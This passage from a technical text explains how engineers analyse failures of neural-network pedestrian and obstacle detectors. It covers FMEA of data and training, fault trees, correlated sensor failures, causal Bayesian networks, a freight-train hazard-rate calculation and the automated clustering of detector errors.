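The row on spurious correlations covers a network that has learned, for example, that a tall dark shape beside a kerb is a person. The team changes the training set and measures how well the network separates the concept of a person from the things that usually surround people. On the road, a plausibility check can discard a "pedestrian" whose position jumps three metres between two images.

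The final row has no design-time measure because the world changes after training. For example, a shop chain might put up a new kind of life-size advertising figure. The remaining defence is a monitor that recognises inputs unlike the training data. Its diagnostic coverage is hard to establish in advance because testers cannot sample things that do not exist yet. They have to use stand-ins, and good results on these are rather weak evidence that the monitor will recognise objects that are actually new.

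In the two rows without an operation-time measure, training alone has to make the error rate low enough. Suppose the car can tolerate one uncaught error of a given class in 10,000 encounters. If the network errs at rate *e* and an operation-time measure catches a share *c* of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors is *e*(1 − *c*). A measure that catches 90% of errors therefore allows the network to err once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 10,000. To support the stricter rate with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 independent encounters without an error, compared with about 3,000 for the looser rate. A team that cannot reach the stricter rate has to change the component's surroundings instead. Burton gives the example of lower speeds in certain weather, and expects that for many applications no convincing argument will be possible without some restriction of this kind.

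Burton also concludes that training should target the classes of error for which no effective operation-time measure may exist. The text, though not the table, gives false negatives as the example. Filters can remove many false positives, so developers can accept more false boxes in exchange for fewer missed people. For example, if a lower confidence threshold raises the number of false boxes from 2 to 10 an hour, a filter that requires a box in three consecutive images and removes 90% of the false ones brings it down to 1. But the filter also delays every true detection by two images, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m. Any new operation-time measure must therefore be analysed with the guide words too.

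### The same reasoning for data and training

Several causes in Burton's table lie in the training data, so it makes sense to analyse the data directly. In ISO's specification 8800, the subclause on dataset safety analysis (11.4.3) comes before those on dataset requirements, design and implementation. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Qualcomm, describes how to follow the specification. It applies the analysis at all three stages, and recommends HAZOP for requirements and design, and FMEA for design and implementation.

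The analyst combines a guide word with a property that the dataset should have. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from the specification, including completeness, correctness, independence and representativeness, and use guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". Combining "no" with completeness could give a dataset without pedestrians at night. As before, the analyst then reasons forward to the hazard, in which the network misses a person in the dark and the car, which is permitted to drive at night, drives towards them. "Less" could give a dataset with too few obstacles at close range, and "wrong" could give one in which annotators labelled boxes around prams as luggage. In its data safety guidance, the SCSC, a British club for engineers of safety-critical systems, has added the guide word "insufficient" and a "Goldilocks" property, which means having neither too much data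 nor too little.

A violation of independence between training and test data causes no hazard of its own, but it hides other hazards. If neighbouring frames of one video end up in both sets, the network is no worse, but the test result overstates its performance. Abbaspour and colleagues cite work on map-building networks whose performance dropped significantly once the training and test data came from separate places. Such a violation therefore deserves a high place in the table, even though its "effect on the car" column looks empty.

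The analysis should end in dataset requirements, but these can easily be too weak. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues is for at least 10,000 annotated images. Their test cases correctly reject a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, but 10,000 annotated images of sunny streets would pass. A requirement derived from a forward analysis would specify the condition, for example 500 different people in front of a low sun.

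Mistakes can also enter when people collect data and train the network. A process FMEA has a row for each way a step can go wrong, and car makers have long used it in their factories. Technical report 5469 recommends one for the training of networks before deployment, to remove sources of "bias and limitation", but the Bureau of Indian Standards edition covers this in only a few sentences. Those sentences also mention a variant, classification FMEA, for perception systems that sort objects into classes.

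In *Introducing The ML FMEA* (2025), Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving truck company Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland try to fill that gap. They divide the work into eleven steps, from collecting requests for data to analysing feedback from the deployed model, and supply a template with failure modes, causes and good practices for each. In the step "collect data", one failure is that collection takes too long and the model learns from outdated material, such as images from the wrong season. If filming for the pedestrian detector slipped from January to April, for example, the data would leave out the low winter sun. The independence problem recurs in "validate model", where a test set derived from the training data gives a false sense of reliability.

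The template is useful as a checklist, and a safety assessor will recognise its layout. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to demonstrate its benefits in a real project.

### Rating a row without a failure history

A table for a real detector can run to hundreds of rows, and the team has to decide which to work on first. The usual guide is the risk priority number, the product of the scores for severity, occurrence and detection, but for a new network the occurrence score is a guess. If the row for backlit pedestrians has a severity of 10 and a detection score of 4, on scales from 1 to 10, an analyst who guesses 2 for occurrence gets 80, and one who guesses 7 gets 280. Compared with another row at 150, the backlit-pedestrian row would have lower priority under the first guess and higher priority under the second.

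Schmitt and colleagues keep the three scores unchanged. There is a case for this in a process FMEA, because some process failures can be counted. If a second annotator checks 1,000 boxes and finds 12 wrong, the team has an occurrence rate for labelling errors. But the team still doesn't know how many missed pedestrians those errors will cause.

Teams can rate the situation instead of the component before a network exists, because the severity, exposure and controllability ratings behind an ASIL don't require a failure rate for the network. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) use this approach in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* for camera-based perception in cars that drive themselves at least some of the time. They start from five known limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs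 and lack of robustness. For each limitation, they name a hazard and rate it by the ISO 26262 scheme. They then assess the same limitations from an attacker's perspective, rating impact and feasibility according to a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

The security half gives the clearer ranking. Pavlitska and colleagues rate nine threats. They rate all five that exploit poor generalisation or lack of robustness as high risk, and the other four as medium or low. In their analysis, implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, have a relatively low impact on safety but pose a greater security risk, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. Overall, they find that the importance of a limitation depends on whether the analyst is considering accidents or attacks.

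The authors also state the main weakness, which is that the levels rest on their own judgment, without incident data or a panel of other experts. The table's rows are also hard to compare, because the row on implausible outputs assumes a driver who may be able to regain control, while the row on robustness refers to cars with no driver to fall back on. Without a driver, controllability would be poor in both rows, and the gap between them would shrink. Starting from limitations also produces at least one row that is hard to trace forward to a hazard. A lack of explainability does not cause a wrong box in any image, and the authors describe it as not directly hazardous.

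Ratings of this kind set the standard a component must meet but don't measure whether it does. Low ratings can also give false comfort. The category below ASIL A, called QM for "quality management", requires only ordinary quality processes. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a persistent misunderstanding that QM components cannot cause hazards through functional insufficiencies. As a result, teams often leave learned QM components out of rigorous safety evaluation, although ISO 21448 still applies to them.

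Expert judgment is the other early substitute. The SCSC encourages projects to develop their own scales for severity and likelihood, which at least forces a team to write down what each score means. If two groups score the same rows separately, they can see how much the result depends on who does the scoring. If their rankings differ widely, the scores are little more than opinions, though the rows on which the groups disagree are a good place to start testing.

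Once the team has collected the training images, it can count how many pedestrians appear in each condition. If only 40 of 200,000 stand in front of a low sun, the team has reason to expect errors in that condition. Counting takes little effort and can be done months before any test results are available. But the count is only a rough guide to the error rate, since a network may handle backlit pedestrians after seeing similar ones at dusk, or fail in a condition that thousands of images cover.

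After training, measured error rates for each condition are the best substitute and should replace the team's earlier guesses. They are still uncertain when the number of tests is small. If the network misses nobody in 300 independent sequences with a low sun, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a network with that rate would have a (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of missing nobody. This calculation does not apply to 300 sequences from one afternoon, because they are not independent. Diagnostic coverage can similarly replace the detection score, provided the team separates the chance that tests reveal a weakness before release from the chance that the car detects the error on the road. The two are easily mixed up in the single score of a classic table.

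### An FMEA without scores

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) proposes AI-FMEA, which sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system senses and acts, the conduct of AI agents, and networks of agents with their governance. Its summary table leaves out the rating columns and lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls. Most concern agents that use tools and keep memories, but the rows on drift, brittleness and miscalibration apply to a pedestrian detector.

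The column for detection signals is the most useful part. For drift, where the inputs gradually move away from the training data, the signals include a shift in the network's internal representations and new errors on "sentinel" cases, a fixed set of examples that engineers can rerun regularly. The team can build an alarm from these signals, but not from a detection score of 6. However, the table doesn't help a team with money for three controls choose among its twelve rows. Pan and colleagues' paper is a perspective paper, and its case studies demonstrate statistical models for failure data rather than a completed AI-FMEA.

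One of these case studies shows what it would take to fill in an occurrence column with data from road tests. Pan and colleagues use 479 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported from tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Mileage is needed too, because the raw counts rank the companies differently than the rates do. Even with mileage, a trend can be uncertain. Waymo's rate appears to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points under the simplest model, which assumes that events vary no more than they would by chance. They varied more, and correcting for this raises the standard error to 1.6 points, which is too large to distinguish the decline from no change.

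These figures cover whole cars over two years, and a single row, such as missed pedestrians in low sun, would be based on far fewer events. Pan and colleagues add that evidence is no longer valid once the model changes, so a rate from last year's network is a starting guess for this year's. Field records are therefore most useful for components that change slowly and are driven a lot, and few learned components fit that description during development.

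### How the table goes wrong

A full table can still be nearly worthless. The most common fault, at least in published templates, is generic rows. In the template from Schmitt and colleagues, incomplete data collection leads to an incomplete training dataset, which is almost a repetition. A template has to be general, but a project that adopts such a row unchanged has a problem. If the row would fit equally well in the table for a different product, such as a network that sorts parcels, it contains nothing about pedestrians, streets or this particular car. "Poor generalisation", which appears in three of the six rows of Burton's excerpt, has the same defect. It means only that the network does worse on new images, and a working table would have to specify which ones.

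Another fault is listing a cause that no one can test. "Underspecification" probably applies to every network that detects pedestrians, so no result could count against it. The team can recognize such a cause when they cannot name an experiment whose outcome would make them delete the entry. "Annotators skipped people who were less than half visible" is testable because the team can relabel the images, retrain, and see whether the bounding boxes appear earlier. They should train several networks with each set of labels, since two training runs on identical data can also differ a little.

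A measure without a metric can be marked complete with no evidence that it worked. If the measure is "collect more diverse data", someone can collect some and mark it done, but nobody can say how much the error rate fell because nobody wrote down what to measure. Sometimes the measure does not address the cause of the error. The template by Schmitt and colleagues pairs inadequate feature engineering, meaning a poor choice of the properties the model gets to work with, with the advice to document all transformations of the data. Good records help an engineer find the mistake later, but they do not correct the model.

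A metric can also measure the wrong thing. In Burton's table, the metric for a balanced training set is coverage of the operational design domain. Coverage shows that the set contains images of the domain's conditions, but not whether the network learned from them. The row needs a second metric for that, such as the miss rate on new images from the same conditions. If coverage rises from 60% to 95% and the miss rate does not change, the added images have not reduced the hazard.

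## Working backward from a hazard with fault trees and causal networks

Fault trees show which errors must coincide before the car drives towards someone. In *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) note that ISO 21448 recommends an adapted form of fault tree analysis, together with STPA and statistics on how often triggering conditions occur. They consider fault trees too restrictive when several sensors can fail for the same reason, and propose a causal network instead.

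### A fault tree for a missed pedestrian

The wording of the top event decides what the tree will cover. "The car hits someone" would bring in the brakes, the tyres and the pedestrian's own behaviour. A narrower top event for the perception function is that a pedestrian is in the car's path, but after the comparison of camera and radar the car has no record of anything there. The tree beneath it could look like this:

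- The car has no record of the pedestrian if either of these occurs (OR):
  - The comparison software discards a correct detection.
  - Camera and radar both miss the pedestrian (AND):
    - The camera channel misses if any of these occurs (OR):
      - The camera fails and the car does not notice.
      - The network is unreliable on backlit figures AND the sun is low behind the pedestrian.
      - The network is unreliable on partly hidden people AND the pedestrian steps out beside a parked van.
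    - The radar channel misses if either of these occurs (OR):
      - The radar fails and the car does not notice.
      - The radar cannot separate a person from a large metal object AND the pedestrian steps out beside a parked van.

If the events under a gate are independent, an AND multiplies their probabilities. An OR roughly adds them, as long as they are small.

The lowest entries in a tree are its basic events. Three of the causes here pair an insufficiency with a triggering condition, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) models errors in automated driving the same way. A triggering condition such as low sun occurs only some of the time, so it has a frequency. The network's insufficiency is present in every copy of the car until the developers retrain the network, so a probability of 0.3 for it could only express the team's uncertainty.

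*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a similar fault tree for an aircraft emergency braking system that recognises a sign in camera images. One basic event in the tree is a malfunction of sign detection, which represents insufficient performance of the learned component rather than a random hardware failure. The analysis assumes that the camera works normally and that nothing in view could be mistaken for the sign. The second assumption would not hold for pedestrian detection on a city street, where posters and shop-window dummies could be mistaken for people.

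The main result of a fault tree is its list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. The pedestrian tree has seven minimal cut sets. One is the software error, and each of the other six pairs one of the three camera causes with one of the two radar causes. The right-hand column leaves out the insufficiencies because the team already knows they are present.

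| Minimal cut set | What still has to happen |
| --- | --- |
| Comparison software discards a detection | Software error |
| Camera fails; radar fails | Two hardware failures |
| Camera fails; radar weak near metal; parked van | Camera failure and a van |
| Network weak on backlit figures; low sun; radar fails | Low sun and a radar failure |
| Network weak on backlit figures; low sun; radar weak near metal; parked van | Low sun and a van |
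| Network weak on partly hidden people; parked van; radar fails | A van and a radar failure |
| Network weak on partly hidden people; radar weak near metal; parked van | A van |

The team should work on the last row before the one with two hardware failures, even though the last row has three events and engineers often look first at the cut sets with the fewest. Two of its three events are permanent, and the van affects both branches, so a single ordinary circumstance is enough to put both sensors at risk. This combination will not cause a miss every time, because each weakness only makes a miss more likely.

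### Hardware faults and insufficiencies in one model

A fault tree for a whole car can have hundreds of entries, and the people who know the radar are rarely the people who trained the neural network. Component fault trees divide the work by component. *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) demonstrates them on a self-driving toy vehicle with a front camera, a neural network and infrared distance sensors. Each component has its own small tree, with possible output errors at the top and internal failures and possible input errors at the bottom. Connecting outputs to inputs along the vehicle's signal paths produces the full tree.

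Marc Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, extended these into component fault and deficiency trees. In a 2023 conference talk, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller defines a deficiency as an insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. A Siemens patent, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), shows a typical element. An OR gate joins an internal hardware failure to a deficiency of the machine learning algorithm, and an AND gate joins the result to a mitigation, such as a run-time check. For this logic to work, the mitigation event must represent the check failing to catch the error.

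Suppose that the camera hardware has a one in a million chance of failing in each encounter with a pedestrian. One encounter in 1,000 involves low sun, and the network misses 2% of the pedestrians in those encounters, which adds 20 misses per million encounters. If a run-time check catches 90% of errors, the element's output is wrong in (1 + 20) × 0.1 = 2.1 encounters per million. With both kinds of cause in one model, the team can see that more reliable camera hardware would hardly help. However, a single figure of 90% is probably too simple, because a check can easily detect a dead camera but may rarely detect that a working network has missed someone. Each cause needs its own mitigation event with its own diagnostic coverage.

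Zeller reports that the cut sets for the toy vehicle showed where mitigations were missing, and that different experts could build their elements separately. The case study suggests that the method is feasible, but doesn't show that it finds more hazards than two separate analyses would. The patent describes attaching probabilities to deficiencies, but according to the talk, no approach for quantifying them was available yet. The talk mentions Bayesian networks as a possible solution.

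Zeller also raises, as an open point, that it may sometimes be better to model an insufficiency and its triggering condition as separate elements. The parked van is such a case. If the network's tree contains "misses people beside vans" and the radar's tree contains "merges people with vans", each as a single event, the software that computes cut sets treats them as unrelated, and the van no longer appears as a common cause. The patent provides for an analysis of "common cause deficiencies", but someone has to mark those deficiencies.

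### When one cause affects both sensors

The usual calculation for a fault tree assumes that its basic events are independent. Suppose camera and radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. The first line below assumes independence. The second assumes that most misses happen in the 1% of encounters where someone steps out beside a van, and that each sensor then misses 9% of people:

- Independent: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million
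- Shared cause: 0.01 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.000081, or 81 in a million

Each sensor's overall miss rate is practically the same in both cases, so testing the sensors separately would not reveal the difference.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives a general formula for the probability that two components both fail. If each fails with a small probability *p*, and their failures have correlation *ρ*, this probability is about *ρp* + *p*². In the van example, *ρ* is only about 0.08, but the first term is 80 times as large as the second.

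Their experiments, which trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or classify small photographs, produced much higher correlations. When both networks learned from the same data, their errors had a correlation of about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate data reduced this to about 0.58 and 0.65, while using a different architecture had almost no effect. At a correlation of 0.58, a second network with a miss rate of one in 1,000 would catch only about 42% of the first one's misses. Special training could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks worse.

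Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not apply directly to physically different sensors, such as camera and radar. A radar should share fewer weaknesses with a camera than a second camera would. But a developer who claims the sensors are independent has to support the claim, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

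Some shared causes are easy to find in component documentation. Under ISO 21448, a supplier can develop a component as an "element out of context", without knowing the car it will go into. According to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), the component's documentation then lists its triggering conditions, the resulting insufficiencies and the assumptions about its use. A car maker can compare the lists for camera and radar. If both include water on the sensor's surface, spray from a wet road belongs in the tree once, above both sensors.

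Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, find that earlier work on cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) mostly studies single faults and considers such combinations only marginally. They sort sensor faults by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and interactions between these. They also released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded sensor data. An engineer could use it to add heavy spray to the camera images and radar scans from the same drive and count how often both detectors fail together. Their examples show the altered data but do not measure joint failure rates.

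A fault tree can represent the van because the van is either there or not. Traffic density is harder to represent. It varies by degree, and it can disturb one sensor directly while also making it more likely that something hides the pedestrian from the other. A tree of independent yes-or-no events cannot represent a condition that changes the probability of another condition.

### The difference between observing and intervening

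A causal Bayesian network can represent this. Each node is a variable, such as the weather, and can have more than two states. Arrows run from causes to effects, and a single condition can have arrows to several sensors and to other conditions. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states. Gansch and colleagues want experts to draw the arrows, but they want the tables filled from data because people are prone to bias when they estimate probabilities.

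Engineers can also use the arrows to calculate the effect of a change, which can differ from the apparent effect in the same data. Gansch and colleagues demonstrate this with a camera-based detector whose miss rate depends on the weather and on luminance, the intensity of the light from an object. Weather also affects luminance, since sunny scenes are usually bright and snowy ones are often dark. The table gives Gansch and colleagues' probabilities for bright scenes, and the middle column is calculated from those probabilities.

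| Weather | Share of all scenes | Share of bright scenes | Miss rate in bright scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun | 60% | 82.5% | 4% |
| Rain | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Snow | 10% | 2.5% | 10.5% |

An engineer who only observes will select the bright scenes and count the misses. Most of these scenes are sunny, so their miss rate is 0.825 × 4% + 0.15 × 8% + 0.025 × 10.5%, or about 4.8%. The average over all scenes is 5.5%, so brightness appears to help.

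To intervene, the engineer deletes the network's arrow from weather to luminance and sets luminance to "high". This makes every scene bright while each weather condition keeps its usual frequency. The miss rate becomes 0.6 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.5%, or about 5.9%. Brightness alone therefore makes the detector slightly worse. It looked helpful only because bright scenes tend to have good weather. Weather is a confounder, a common cause that distorts the comparison.

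Gansch and colleagues then calculate how adjusting image brightness before detection would change the share of pedestrians the detector misses, which is 5.5% without adjustment. An adjustment designed from the correlation makes images brighter and raises the miss rate slightly, to 5.66%. One designed from the causal analysis moves images towards medium brightness and lowers the rate slightly, to 5.39%.

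All these probabilities are invented. The example also assumes that changing the brightness in software is equivalent to changing the light itself. That is optimistic, because software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

Engineers can still make this mistake with a Bayesian network if they use it only to calculate probabilities from observations. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, converts a fault tree for failed object detection into a network and names adverse weather and occlusion (something hiding the object) as the most significant contributors. Their posterior probabilities, the chances that each condition was present given that detection failed, are 45.76% and 58.72% respectively. If the weather were bad 45% of the time, a posterior of 45.76% would not indicate that it contributes to failures. To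 choose a safety measure, an engineer needs to know how far the failure rate would drop if the condition were removed.

### The same two sensors as a tree and as a network

Gansch and colleagues also model a perception system with two different sensors, each with its own detection software, and a fusion step that combines the results. Object size and occlusion affect sensor 1, while traffic density and distance affect sensor 2. The fault tree treats these four conditions as independent. The causal network adds arrows from traffic density and object size to occlusion, because dense traffic hides more objects and small objects are easier to hide. It also replaces the fault tree's deterministic gates with probabilistic ones, so when both sensors miss an object, the fused result misses it in 95% of cases.

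This changes the order in which an engineer would work on the conditions. One common measure ranks conditions by how strongly the probability of the top event responds to a small change in each condition's probability. By this measure, occlusion ranks third of four in the fault tree but first in the network. Another measure compares the current miss rate with the rate if a condition never occurred. Removing dense traffic would eliminate the top event in the fault tree but would reduce misses by a factor of about 3.6 in the network, because there sensor 2 sometimes fails in light traffic too.

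Observing and intervening also give different results for occlusion. Unoccluded objects have a miss rate 2.49 times lower than average, but removing all occlusion, for instance with a better camera position, would lower the average rate only by a factor of 1.97. The difference arises because unoccluded objects also tend to be large and to appear in light traffic.

Gansch and colleagues then intervene on two conditions at once, which resembles a search for cut sets. The worst pair is heavy occlusion with dense traffic, which makes a miss about 32 times as likely as it is with no occlusion and light traffic. According to their tables, the miss rate rises from roughly one object in 42,000 to one in 1,300. Heavy occlusion alone multiplies the miss rate by about 4, and dense traffic alone by about 10. The pair is so harmful because it affects both sensors, and the fusion step works much like an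 AND gate. Heavy occlusion and a small object both affect sensor 1, and together they multiply the miss rate by only about 10.

The dependence between the sensors adds only 6% to the fused system's miss rate, so the factor of 32 does not measure how much harm the shared cause does. With the tables as printed, the system misses about 1.86 objects in 10,000. It would miss about 1.76 if the two sensors had the same individual miss rates but failed independently. Gansch and colleagues also divide the effect of dense traffic by path. The path through occlusion and sensor 1 alone accounts for about 2% of the effect, and the direct path through sensor 2 accounts for 82%. The rest appears only when both paths act together. An engineer would therefore start by improving how sensor 2 handles dense traffic.

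These numbers are constructed too. Gansch and colleagues say the numbers resemble a realistic application but do not come from an implemented system, and they leave validation with real data to future work. The example shows that analysts can answer questions with a causal network that they cannot answer with a fault tree, but it does not show how strongly the errors of a real camera and radar depend on each other.

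Like the tree, the network contains only the causes that someone has drawn. If nobody adds arrows from road spray to both sensors, the calculation again treats their failures in spray as independent. The network's tables also grow quickly. Sensor 1 has two causes with three states each, so its table needs nine miss rates, and a third such cause would raise that to 27. Some of these combinations will be rare on the road, so the team will have little data for them.

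For most teams, it makes sense to draw the fault tree first and turn it into a causal network only in the parts where conditions affect each other or where one condition affects several sensors. The branches for hardware failures can usually stay as they are.

### From a fault tree to a hazard rate for freight trains

Road vehicle examples rarely go as far as a hazard rate per hour. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), a study from the University of Bremen, does so for driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h on ordinary, unfenced track. The analysis starts from the top event that the detection system reports no obstacle although one is present. The maximum acceptable rate for this event is 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in about 1,100 years of continuous operation.

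The design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, and each channel has its own camera. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

The fault tree for one module has a branch in which the channels disagree and the voter handles this wrongly, and another in which both channels fail at once. Gleirscher and colleagues turn the tree into a Markov model, which describes a system as a set of states with rates for moving between them. They leave the channels' error probabilities open as parameters. Voter and sensor faults turn out to matter very little, so the hazard rate depends almost entirely on how often the channels misclassify an image:

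| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed | 0.04 |
| Both channels of a module miss it | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate, with an obstacle or degraded images twice a day | 2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The result is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would miss the target by a wide margin. The study reports a single-module rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, although its formula, 2/24 × 0.0016, gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The discrepancy does not affect the final figure.

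Everything after the first row depends on the channels being independent, and Gleirscher and colleagues argue that they are. The channels have separate cameras, processors, wiring and power supplies. To check that the two kinds of software don't classify images in a similar way, they propose to identify the pixels that decided each result and test statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. Weather remains an unavoidable common cause, but they set it aside because a camera can detect when an image has no discernible shapes, as in fog, or is filled with noise, as in snow, and the train then stops.

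Each of these arguments leaves a gap. Thin fog can lower the contrast of every image without removing all shapes, so all six channels could get worse before any of them reports a problem. The pixel test can miss shared failures, because two programs can rely on different parts of an image and still both overlook a grey tarpaulin on grey gravel. The study proposes this test but reports no results from it. An extended version, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), adds an allowance for kinds of images that testing never revealed, but treats weather in the same way.

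If the two channels of each module had a correlation of 0.6, similar to what Gottschalk and colleagues found for pairs of networks, a module would miss about 2.5% of obstacles instead of 0.16%. The hazard rate would then be more than ten times the target, even with three fully independent modules. A conventional program and a neural network may well be less alike than two networks, but this would have to be measured.

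A cause that affects all six channels would be worse. If one obstacle in 10,000 were of a kind that none of them can detect, the hazard rate would be 2/24 × 0.0001, or about 8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is more than 80 times the target. Such obstacles would have to be rarer than about one in 830,000 to meet the target. More cameras of the same kind would not help. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further, which may be more valuable than the calculation implies because it can also protect against shared causes.

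They also point out that the European rail standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as a safety measure only against random hardware faults. For the learned component, they therefore rely on ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that allows for remaining systematic errors from imperfect machine learning.

The rail industry has not settled on a target either. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) finds that published safety objectives partly diverge, and cites the German project safe.trAIn, which considers a 1% probability of failure per demand appropriate. A single Bremen module, with its assumed 0.16%, would meet that target. So would a pair of channels with a fairly high correlation of 0.2, which would miss about 0.9%.

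## Investigating failures found in validation and operation

Fault trees and causal networks contain only the causes that analysts have included. Investigating failures can add missing causes because it starts from cases in which the system went wrong. But a test campaign may produce hundreds of these cases, and the records usable for investigation include the machine-learned component's behavior without the reasons for it.

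### From a list of failures to a proposed cause

Suppose the pedestrian detector processes recordings of 40,000 encounters with pedestrians, and in 600 of them it draws no box around the pedestrian for many consecutive images. For each of these cases, the team saves the images, the radar log, the software version and the state of the camera. It also saves the network's raw scores and the output of every later processing step. Without those scores and outputs, the team can't tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or a filter deleted a correct box.

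A second annotator finds that 60 of the 600 cases are labelling errors, not detector failures, for instance because the "pedestrian" is a shop-window dummy. The second annotator should also check a sample of images that produced no failure, because a person missed by both the first annotator and the network would not appear on the list.

Of the remaining 540 cases, 330 could not contribute to a hazard because the person was far away or behind a barrier. The team keeps the other 210. These include cases in which the radar made the car slow down, because the radar may not help when the next person stands beside a van.

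The team then groups similar cases. Perhaps 90 show people in front of a low sun, 45 show people partly hidden by parked vehicles, 35 show people carrying large objects, and 40 resemble nothing else on the list. For each group, someone must propose a cause specific enough for a test to disprove. One such cause is "low sun behind a person washes out the outline of dark clothing", which implies that the network would detect the same person at noon or in a white coat. "The lighting was difficult" is too vague to disprove.

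### Changing one factor

To test the low-sun explanation, the team rebuilds the 90 scenes in a simulator and first runs them unchanged. If the network fails in only 70 of the copies, the other 20 can't be used, because the simulation lacks something that mattered. In the 70 usable scenes, the team raises the sun to its midday position and changes nothing else. This is an intervention, which can give a different result from comparing sunny and cloudy recordings.

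Suppose the network now detects 60 of the 70 people. Some of these repairs may have nothing to do with the sun. The team picked these scenes because the network had failed in them, and some were probably so borderline that almost any small change might reverse the result. The team can use a control run to estimate how many. If repainting a parked car across the street also repairs 15 scenes, the sun accounts for roughly 45 of the 60 repairs.

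The team also runs the test in reverse. It takes 1,000 scenes that the network handled well under a high sun, lowers the sun, and counts the new misses. The first test shows whether low sun was necessary for the known failures, and the second shows how often it is enough to cause new ones. A few repeats on a closed track, with the same person at noon and in the late afternoon, can then show whether the effect also occurs with a real camera.

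Low sun is the triggering condition, but it does not explain why the network is weak in backlit scenes. One possible reason is a shortage of backlit training images, which the team tests separately. The team trains one set of networks with 2,000 additional backlit images and another with 2,000 additional images of ordinary scenes. If both sets improve equally on backlit people, the shortage of backlit images was not the reason.

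The results help the team decide which part of the system to change:

| Where the cause lies | Finding that points there | Possible measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | Annotators disagree on whether a person on an electric scooter is a pedestrian | Define the class and relabel the images |
| Data | Extra backlit images help more than the same number of other images | Collect backlit images |
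| Model | Extra images of distant people do not help, but processing the image at a higher resolution does | Change the architecture |
| Sensor | People looking at the raw image cannot find the pedestrian either | Fit a camera that copes better with glare, or add another sensor |
| Post-processing | The network drew a box and a plausibility check discarded it | Change the check |

After the repair, the team needs new test images, because repaired cases no longer count as evidence.

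### How software groups failures

A person can sort 210 cases by eye, but not several thousand. From 2020 to 2022, a group centered on the University of Luxembourg developed three methods that automate the grouping, working mostly with networks that monitor the driver rather than the road. Many of the test cases came from IEE, a supplier of sensors for car interiors.

The first method is HUDD, short for "heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of DNNs" (deep neural networks). Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, group failures by what the network relied on when it gave the wrong answer. For each image, a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of that answer and passes it back through the network. Each neuron receives a share in proportion to its contribution to the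 layer above. The result for any one layer is a grid of relevance scores, or heatmap. The distance between two images *a* and *b* is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their heatmaps *A* and *B*:

d(*a*, *b*) = √ Σ (*A*ᵢⱼ − *B*ᵢⱼ)²

Two photographs with different backgrounds can therefore be close together if the network used the same features in both. The clustering algorithm starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the variation within groups. HUDD chooses the number of groups beyond which further splitting would hardly make them more uniform. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.

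The software does not name the groups, so an engineer looks at about five images from each and writes down what they have in common. For a network that classifies the direction of a driver's gaze, HUDD sorted 5,371 errors into 16 groups, so the engineer would inspect about 80 images, or 1.5% of the errors. In some groups the pupil was barely visible. In others the gaze fell close to the boundary between two directions. One group showed eyes looking straight ahead, a direction for which the developers had not defined a class. For a network that classifies head positions, the images in two groups showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images and which few analysts would have included in an FMEA table.

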